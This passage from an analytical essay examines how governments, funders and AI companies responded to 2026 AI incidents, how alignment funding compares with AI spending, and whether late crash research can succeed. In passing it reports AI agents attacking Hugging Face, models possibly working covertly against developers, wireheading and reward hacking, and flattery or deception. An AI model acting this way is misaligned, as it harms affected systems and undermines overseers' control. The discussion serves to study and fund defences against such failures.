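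Governments responded as well, though some of what looks like a response had begun earlier. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its safety work from the inside, saying this would support its commitments under the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Altman had already promised outside evaluators two weeks before the signing, so the accord cannot be the only reason for these assessments. The incidents probably made outside scrutiny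 hard to refuse, and Amodei and then the White House proposed forms it could take.

California's lawsuit cites the incidents and would have looked quite different without them. But the breach does not appear to have prompted the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading AI companies, which Reuters confirmed at the end of September. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

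The same caution applies to legislation. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, but legislators had finished it by April 2026. In the European Union, a law that came into force on 27 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That law also came out of earlier negotiations. When legislation takes years, the laws governments pass just after a warning shot may even delay or weaken regulation.

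### Resistance, and the time that remains

Events in the second half of 2026 support Schubert's view that people would not forget harm from AI as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Four and a half months after the breach, California was suing, evaluators were moving into OpenAI, and the heads of the two leading companies were publicly discussing how to slow down. This was a good deal of attention for a fairly mild warning shot in which nobody had died. It helped that the incidents came in a series, as the work of DeLeo and colleagues would suggest.

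Turning the attention into binding limits proved much harder. As the accord was signed, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His position makes some sense if each company can recognise its own dangerous models in time to hold them back, because a general slowdown would also deprive everyone of the benefits of safe models. OpenAI and Anthropic had just shown that companies might not notice the danger in time.

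Financial pressure also discourages a pause. Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, and the buyers presumably want the company to grow. A company that pauses alone also faces the free-rider problem, and Amodei says only a law can make everyone comply.

His proposals for that law resemble the built alarms that Grace described. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new round of training, before using a model internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. An official could then follow a rule instead of having to decide, in the middle of a commercial race, whether she was overreacting. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than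 people an AI system could become. Both plans would still have to get through Congress, which took fourteen years to pass a law on oil spills.

Nobody can yet say whether the warning came early enough, because nobody knows when it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe. The responses give some idea of how much time a warning shot can add. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, and Anthropic planned at least six weeks. Those weeks are useful for repairing security and moving staff, but they would make little difference to a research problem that takes years. Meanwhile, the companies kept expanding use of their existing models. In December OpenAI reversed its plan to cut off a coding tool owned by SpaceX, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new deal gives more developers and businesses access to the Astra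 models.

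## How much money and labour AI alignment has received

Short pauses in AI development are most useful if alignment researchers already have the money and staff to use the time. If the response premise is right, both should grow as the danger comes closer, and on the whole they have. Known spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017, and donors expected to give around $1.8 billion in 2026. But the cost of building advanced AI rose about as fast, and most of the safety money came from a few donors who had started worrying long before there were many visible signs of danger.

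### Grants since 2015

Elon Musk made the first large gift in January 2015, giving $10 million for research to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that its members spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

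For later years, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up grants from funders' public databases. It counts research on reducing existential and similar risks from advanced AI, but not work on privacy, fairness, disinformation or jobs. By that definition, funders gave $111.2 million in 2024. More than half, $63.6 million, came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

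Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the foundation's own figure for 2024, which is much higher at $168 million. This includes security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people), and may also include grants missing from the public database. Switching from one count to the other partway through a series would therefore show growth that never happened. By its own count, Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August 2026 alone.

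*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists eleven funders whose grants add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are guesses. For example, the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double its apparent total for the first half of 2026. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gave it to another to distribute.

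| Year | Amount | Estimate from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety |
| 2024 | $111 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* | Main funders' grants for research on risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
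| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | Its own grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | About $550 million | *AI safety funder bulletin*, added up | Eleven funders' grants for AI safety, broadly defined |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Coefficient Giving | Its own grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion (expected) | *AI safety funder bulletin*, added up | Eleven funders' grants for AI safety, broadly defined |

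Only part of this money pays for alignment in the strict sense. The British government's AI Security Institute launched one fund that does, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million (about $36 million) from governments, companies and foundations, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The contributions were often small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports a Canadian contribution of $1 million.

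Coefficient has since promised $160 million, more than four times the project's total, to a new organisation called Resolution. Led by Geoffrey Irving, Resolution aims to make alignment research more rigorous and to automate part of it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm, while the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The firm part alone nearly equals what the main funders gave in 2024 on the narrow count.

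Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on alignment. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* roughly estimates a combined $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This figure is the number of safety researchers multiplied by an average salary, then doubled to cover other costs. The estimate was probably too low even when it was new, because experiments on the largest models need a lot of computing power.

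### Compared with the cost of building AI

Comparing safety funding with a single leading developer's spending is one way to check whether that funding has kept pace with AI. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lost about £302 million in 2017 on revenue of £54 million, so it spent about £356 million, or $460 million. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it expected to spend about $8.7 billion.

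CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI also expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. This implies revenue of about $35 billion and spending of about $80 billion in 2026. The company's third-quarter results are roughly consistent with these figures. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter.

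The ratios below are calculated from these figures. The 2024 safety total combines Coefficient's own $168 million with the $48 million that other funders gave on the narrow count.

| Year | Safety funding | One developer's spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | DeepMind: $460 million | 2.0% |
| 2024 | $216 million | OpenAI: $8.7 billion | 2.5% |
| 2026 | $1.8 billion | OpenAI: $80 billion | 2.3% |

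The ratio barely changed over nine years because both amounts in it grew nearly 200-fold. Coefficient's own giving fell as a share of OpenAI's spending, from 1.9% in 2024 to about 1.3% in 2026, but newer funders made up most of the difference.

Safety funding would look worse against the spending of the whole industry, which now has several very large developers. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. But a developer's spending includes the cost of serving its customers, and the grants exclude companies' own safety spending. The ratios show that funding did not lag far behind one leading company or catch up with it, but they are too rough to show more than that.

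Whether a steady 2% share is good news depends on what alignment requires. If it requires a fixed set of discoveries, the share hardly matters, and 200 times as much money helps a great deal. If each more capable generation of systems fails in new ways, researchers have to keep up with developers, and a steady share means their position relative to developers has not improved.

### People and papers

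The number of people working in the field has grown more slowly than its funding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy, advocacy and similar work rose from 100 to 500. The estimates come from a list of organisations and a guess at how many people each one employs, based mostly on its website.

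One reader of the analysis, who worked at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another, a technical safety researcher at a university, thought the total was too low because many people work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The company figures are especially rough, at 40 technical safety staff for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, together about one in seven of the technical total. Among government bodies, Britain's institute had about 75 people, the European AI Office 50 and the American centre 10.

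Safety is also a small part of published research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although the yearly number of such papers had roughly quadrupled. The estimate included work on fairness and on explaining models' decisions, so the share about aligning systems more capable than people must have been much smaller.

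Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its giving. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, but reviewers shortlisted only 101 and the project funded 60, so many applicants wanted to do the work but weren't ready for it. The best candidates can also earn more elsewhere. Resolution plans to pay well above academic salaries but can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes had also found it hard to keep their staff.

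### What moved the money

The largest donors' grants to AI safety began to rise steeply only in 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023, close to its yearly average since 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million in 2023 and $13 million in 2024. Together the two gave about $76 million in 2023 and $77 million in 2024.

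The collapse of FTX may be hiding an effect of ChatGPT on funding. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency company behind the fund, went bankrupt 19 days before ChatGPT came out, and some organisations had to return their grants. Donors whom ChatGPT persuaded may have spent 2023 replacing the lost money.

Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. Leading AI scientists signed a statement warning of extinction from AI five weeks later, so the statement cannot have caused that funding. It could have encouraged the $10 million safety fund that several AI companies announced that October, but so could ChatGPT or the months of public argument in between. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had already received grants from Open Philanthropy.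 Donors who had decided years earlier to fund work on AI risk therefore deserve some of the credit for whatever the statement achieved.

Coefficient attributes its acceleration mainly to progress in AI. The head of its AI safety grants cites better models, AI agents that write software, the AI companies' revenue growth and her team's expectation that new donors will soon arrive. The first three are signs that powerful AI is getting closer, but none of the four is a sign of misalignment. People at Coefficient had been watching for signs of approaching powerful AI for about a decade, so they responded to evidence that others could more easily ignore.

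The incidents of 2026 probably had little effect on the total. Coefficient committed its $352 million in the month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it had more than doubled its giving the year before and had sped up its approvals in the spring. At about the time of the attack, the funder bulletin already forecast $1 billion for the year.

The incidents behind public and corporate money are easier to identify. In October Britain announced £120 million more for its AI Security Institute, part of a package of about £600 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and to flaws that AI models had just found in a widely used programming language. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, promised British researchers $250 million of computing power over five years, according to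 The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

Much of this newer money pays for defence against what AI might do. The largest part of the British package goes to biosecurity, and another £130 million goes to protecting computer systems. Governments that see the incidents as hacking will pay for protection against hackers. This spending may save lives, but it does little for alignment research.

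Dates can rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect. The extinction statement, for example, can't have led to the British taskforce, which came first. But dates can't show what donors would have done without ChatGPT or the incidents, and there is no similar world without them for comparison. The record does show fairly clearly that much depended on a few people. Coefficient supplied more than half of the known grants in 2024, and still expected to in 2026.

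That dependence may soon take a different form. Berger expects the stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, some of it for AI safety. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that safety funding would then rise and fall with the value of the companies the researchers are supposed to scrutinise. While share prices are rising, this link supports the response premise, because the wealth arrives as AI advances. But if share prices fell while the technology kept improving, funding would shrink as the danger grew.

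### What was promised and what arrived

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, within four years. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

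Altman said that August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. This differs from the original promise because such work might include testing products before release. Outsiders couldn't check either promise without records of who used the computers. Even if OpenAI had kept the original promise, the amount promised would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew. If that power grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

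OpenAI did better with a smaller pledge, its December 2023 promise of $10 million in grants to outside alignment researchers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $9.9 million of this in 2024. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The gift is substantial for the project, but it equals only about an hour and a half of OpenAI's cash burn at its 2026 rate.

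The sums are far larger at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. It had by then committed to spending $25 billion eventually, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved grants worth $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relaying a report in the *New York Times*. So the foundation seems to be keeping its 2026 pledge, though it has not yet paid out all the money.

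Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money isn't for alignment. The March pledge covers medical research and AI's effects on jobs and mental health, among other things. Through one programme, described in *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets. According to a guess in the funder bulletin, the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, but this includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

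The foundation's record is also a reason to be cautious about the forecast of $40 billion a year, which assumes donors will give away a tenth of their assets annually. A tenth of the foundation's holdings would be almost $17 billion, but it approved $1 billion. Its shares may have been hard to sell, since investors don't expect OpenAI to list until 2027. Coefficient itself says it is unclear how much new money will arrive, or when.

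Some donors pledge their own products. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and support (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*). Nvidia's gift is also access, in its case to computers. Access can be exactly what a researcher needs, but it costs the donor less than the stated value if the list price includes a profit.

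Anthropic moved staff to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. Security engineers can make it harder for a thief to steal a model or for the model to reach systems it shouldn't, so their work matters if alignment fails. But these moves shouldn't count as an equal increase in alignment research.

### Whether this is the response that optimists expected

The record fits fairly well with Paul Christiano's prediction that researchers would shift to relevant work as human-level AI came closer. Funding grew fastest when powerful AI began to look close, and mathematicians and economists now apply for alignment grants. The sums are also no longer trivial compared with what people have asked for. Shulman and Thornley's programme for the United States would spend at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade, and donors giving $1.8 billion a year would exceed that in under six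 years.

Others may see the same figures as evidence of a small and late response. Jones's calculation supported US spending of $300 billion a year, more than 150 times what the eleven funders expect to give, though that sum need not all go to research. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to start new organisations, describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Resolution's founders think that AI far more capable than people might arrive within a few years, and that its developers still work faster and with more resources than the researchers trying to make it safe.

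The totals support the optimists' case less than they seem to, because the response premise is about what people do once the signs are clear, and much of the money came from people who had rejected the case for waiting. Luke Muehlhauser, who doubted in 2013 that elites would handle AI well, now helps choose Coefficient's grants. OpenAI turned to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Coefficient helped start Redwood, which Berger says would not exist without philanthropy. If everyone had waited for an attack like that one, OpenAI might have found nobody ready to investigate it. Somebody else might have founded a similar laboratory in time, but governments had not.

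Coefficient is now trying to help these organisations grow before the next wave of donations arrives. It considers money received today worth more than money received in two years, because an organisation needs time to hire people and make plans, however much money it has.

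## Whether late money can buy solutions in time

The research premise is that people hired with late money can finish the work before the danger arrives. That depends largely on how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once.

### More people or more years

A simple formula for this is

progress per year = L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for a colleague's result.

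Suppose λ is 0.5 and a donor can pay for 100 person-years of research. A hundred people working for one year produce 10 units of progress (the square root of 100). Ten people working for ten years produce about 32 units (the square root of 10, times ten). The slower programme gets three times as much out of the same labour. Other values of λ give very different results:

| λ | 100 people for one year | 10 people for ten years | People needed to do the ten-year programme in one year |
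|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 56 | About 215 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 16 | 1,000,000 |

If λ is 0.75, a donor who waits nine years can catch up by paying for about twice as much labour in total, but if λ is 0.2, she can't catch up however much she spends.

The formula is too generous to late work in one way, because it puts no limit on how fast research can go. With λ at 0.5, it implies that about 130 million people could do the ten-year programme in a day. Real research has serial depth, meaning that some steps must follow one another and extra people can't speed them up. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026), whose growth model appeared earlier, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in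 ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments have the same limitation, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones.

An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would raise the limit on parallel work by letting the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell also thinks that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than this limit has. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on late money, because a field as small as AI safety may be far below its limit. But he adds that hardly anyone has studied how large the limit is.

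### Estimates of λ

Published estimates of λ differ enough to change the answer. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many earlier estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign of publication bias and higher values in studies that measured research by the number of researchers. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates, many based on patents, from about 0.1 to 0.56. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, an assumption borrowed from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, and acknowledges that λ is hard to estimate for a whole economy.

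λ is hard to estimate because research can slow down for two reasons. Researchers may get in each other's way, which λ measures, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find, which economists measure with another number, β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that when progress is steady, dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it gives the ratio of λ to β, but not either number separately.

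Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year while its research workforce grows by 4%, so the ratio is 0.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits that ratio, and so does a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.5. The two pairs predict the same future as long as growth stays steady, but different results from a crash programme. If staff increased a hundredfold overnight, progress would at first be 100 times as fast with a λ of 1, but only about three times as fast with a λ of 0.25. Decades of data from ordinary times may therefore not settle the most important question about late research, which is how much a sudden increase in staff would speed it up.

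Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that it is also hard to decide what to count as research. Progress in computer chess might depend on the few people who write the best chess programs or on everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a new field these two groups grow at very different rates. They report that often no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. This is a sign that the data are poor, not that researchers are useless. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that computing power grew rapidly over the years covered by the data on AI research, so some of the progress that seems to come from research may have come from bigger computers.

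None of these estimates is for alignment research, and λ probably varies with the size of the field. A few hundred people spread over dozens of open problems seldom repeat each other's work, but several hundred thousand would often do so. Late money could therefore be quite effective if it makes the field ten times as large, but much less effective if it makes the field a thousand times as large.

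### The American research effort in the Second World War

The best-known example of successful late research began on 14 June 1940, the day Paris fell to Germany. The science administrator Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that the United States was unprepared for modern war and proposed putting civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt created a committee less than two weeks later, and a year after that he gave Bush a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, report that spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $167.5 million in the fifth. The scientists helped produce radar sets, mass-produced penicillin, malaria treatments and a fuse that set off a shell near its target, for about $536 million in total. They also did the early work on the atomic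 bomb, before the army took it over.

Bush's people saved time in several ways. They gave contracts to the universities and companies most likely to get results quickly, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing. For the bomb, they paid for several methods of enriching uranium on a large scale before anyone knew which would work. Trying the methods one after another would have been much cheaper but slower. Paying for several methods at once is the clearest way money can save time, and it works only when somebody has already thought of the methods.

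The scientists already had a lot to build on. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and German chemists had discovered fission in 1938. In the autumn of 1940, a British delegation brought the United States the cavity magnetron, the crucial part for the new radar. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, wrote that because time was short, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account", and that pure science mostly stopped until the war was over. The crash programme also had a head start, because it began almost 18 months before the United States entered the war.

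Crises can also hamper research. During the war, the American patent office ordered inventors in sensitive fields to keep their applications secret. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at the peak these orders covered more than half of the patents in fields such as radar and cryptography, and up to 90% in some. The secrecy kept the technology from the enemy but made it harder for other inventors to build on the work. A last-minute alignment effort might face the same choice between secrecy and sharing if its results also revealed how to build more powerful systems.

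Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, caution against generalising too freely from the war. For alignment, the main uncertainty is whether researchers already have the basic science they need, as wartime researchers did with fission and the magnetron. If they do, a well-funded programme could plausibly develop it into a solution. Otherwise, the programme would have to produce the basic science quickly, which Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency mostly didn't attempt.

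### How far a crisis redirects research

In 2020, drug research shifted to COVID-19 faster than its usual response to money would have suggested. Agarwal and Gaule (2022) found in *What Drives Innovation?* that a disease with four times the market of another normally attracts only about twice as much research. By that standard, the research effort on COVID-19 was 4 to 26 times as large as its market could explain. The number of clinical trials started worldwide rose by 38% in one year. This displaced little research on other diseases, for which trials fell by less than 2%, according to a later summary by Agarwal and Gaule.

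This is good evidence that research can expand quickly, although more trials don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that only about 5% of the groups in trials of COVID-19 treatments were in trials that were randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. Many hospitals ran small trials of the same few drugs. But one very large British trial showed within months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The small trials are an example of a low λ, and the British trial suggests that good coordination can raise it.

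A crisis also affects which solutions people look for. The economists Kevin Bryan, Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall studied drug development during the pandemic and argued that urgent races draw firms towards quick solutions, such as testing an existing drug, even when a slower project would be worth more. If a quick drug would earn $40 million and a better but slower one $100 million, a firm without rivals develops the better drug. But if there is a 70% chance that a rival takes the market before the better drug is ready, the better drug would earn only $30 million on average, so the firm chooses the quick one. Other firms in the race may choose quick drugs for the same reason.

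In AI, the quick fix would be to train a system until it stops misbehaving on the tests it had just failed. Finding out why it misbehaved would take longer, and the developer's rivals would keep selling their products in the meantime. A warning shot could therefore bring a lot of money for such fixes and much less for research on whether they work on more capable systems.

Getting scientists to change topics is also expensive. The economist Kyle Myers studied how American biomedical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different one. The scientists who applied for these grants also tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Still, moving from one disease to a related one is a small step compared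 with moving from biology or economics to alignment.

### The coronavirus vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best recent example of late money buying a solution. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and several teams began to develop vaccines. Interest in funding them mostly faded after the disease disappeared. In Houston, Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi kept going with public grants and by 2016 had made a batch of a SARS vaccine that was ready for human trials, but they couldn't find anyone to fund the trials. Their vaccine might not have protected people against COVID-19, but the results would have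 given doctors an early idea of how safe such vaccines were. The same team later designed a COVID-19 vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021.

Other groundwork turned out to be more important. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making a protein, so an mRNA vaccine can get the body to produce a harmless piece of a virus and learn to recognise it. For years, injected mRNA caused too much inflammation. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change largely prevented this. Their university had demoted Karikó ten years earlier, after she repeatedly failed to win grants. Other researchers developed the tiny droplets of fat that carry mRNA into cells.

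Scientists also had to know which piece of the virus to use. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein that changes shape as it works, and the most useful antibodies recognise its shape before the change. After MERS, another coronavirus disease, appeared in 2012, a group including Barney Graham of the NIH and Jason McLellan found a way to hold the MERS spike in that earlier shape, and published the method in 2017. Once the new coronavirus's genome was available, Moderna and the NIH settled the design of their vaccine in two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020.

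The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May, two months after that first injection. Its budget started at about $10 billion and reached roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. Moderna received about $955 million for development and $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but in July the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the company's vaccine succeeded. The programme backed six vaccines using three technologies. Manufacturers began production before they knew the trial results, and would have thrown away the doses of any vaccine that failed. According to Gross and Sampat, the programme was deliberately modelled on the Manhattan Project.

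People who favour waiting can point out that nobody had prepared a vaccine for this virus, yet general science, much of it funded to fight other diseases, was advanced enough that a government that had neglected pandemics for years could buy the rest in a few months. Those who favour early work can answer that the money arrived after the hardest steps were finished. Without the earlier research on mRNA and the spike protein, the $18 billion would have gone to slower or less effective vaccines. Neither account is wrong, but they differ on whether to count the years of earlier research as part of the response.

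By contrast, late money has not produced an approved vaccine for HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped that one would be ready for testing in about two years, and researchers have since spent more than $10 billion on the search. The virus mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells, and no existing method was close to overcoming this. A funder could not easily have predicted which of the two viruses would be tractable.

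The vaccine also came too late for many people. COVID-19 had killed more than 1.6 million by mid-December 2020, according to official counts. The American government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of that month but managed only about 3 million. The vaccine was still a great success, because one that arrives after the first wave can still prevent deaths in later ones, whereas an alignment method that arrived eleven months after a system had escaped human control might save nobody.

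### What has to wait until the end

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "endgame safety" for work that people could not do, or did not do, until just before somebody runs AI that could get irreversibly out of control, or even after that. Some of this work can't be done early. For instance, nobody can check a line of code for errors before it exists. Byrnes thinks everyone agrees that endgame safety work is necessary, but that people draw two bad conclusions from this.

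One argument is that AI developers should hurry so that the important late work on alignment can begin. Byrnes compares this to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years, when they would be better off using those years and still doing the late work afterwards. A more careful version is that building advanced AI sooner would make progress more gradual, because less spare computing power would have piled up to allow a sudden leap. Byrnes finds this version fragile because it relies on guessing which obstacles will hold AI back, and in which order.

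The other conclusion is that funders should save their resources for researchers close to the end, who will know how advanced AI works and have early versions to test. Toby Ord includes this advantage of late work in a longer list of timing effects. Byrnes grants that later researchers will be better placed in some ways, but thinks they will be much worse placed in others, most obviously because they will have less time. They would also find it harder to recommend a different design, because companies would already have spent billions on the existing one. And a donor who saves this year's money for later still loses the work researchers could have done this year.

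In 2015, when hardly any of today's AI systems existed, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued for an early start because people could already work on some problems that don't depend on how the machine is built. One was wireheading, in which a system that seeks a reward takes control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Another was the evil genie, which carries out the words of a request in a way nobody wanted. A third was strange decision rules, such as one that would let someone control an AI by threatening it with an absurdly large but very improbable harm.

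Alexander chose at least two of these problems well. In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere restated wireheading and related failures as problems that could be studied in ordinary machine learning, and developers of modern systems now spend considerable effort on them. His third example has been less fruitful so far, since developers don't appear to use research on decision rules when they train their models. Early work can also fail. MIRI, among the first to work on alignment, concluded by the end of 2020 that a research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed.

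The most influential early work used real but weak systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train an AI on a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A program learned to predict the person's choices and rewarded the AI according to those predictions. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

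Researchers then applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summaries of text in 2020. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach. If nobody had started until chatbots became popular, developers would have had to do this work while millions of people were using the product.

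This history supports starting early, but not arbitrarily early. The useful experiments came about five years before the product, when researchers could already learn from existing systems. This partly supports Robin Hanson's view that useful safety work needs concrete systems. Companies might also have invented the method without any concern for safety, because it makes AI much more pleasant to use. It may have sped up the race to build more powerful chatbots by making them popular. It also trains a system to give answers that people approve of, so it can reward persuasive mistakes. The early research was useful, but it left the main problem unsolved.

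### AI systems as researchers

The strongest new argument for waiting is that AI systems will soon do alignment research. If so, work that takes a researcher a year today might take an afternoon of computing in a few years. AI could also speed up steps that must be done in sequence, which adding people can't do. If a mathematician needs a year to think through a proof, hiring more mathematicians won't help her finish sooner, but a machine that thinks fifty times as fast might need only a week.

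*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested how much of this is already possible. The team chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and exploiting flawed goals, for which other researchers had built public tests. For each kind, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared their results and could build on each other's code. A method failed if it damaged the model's general abilities.

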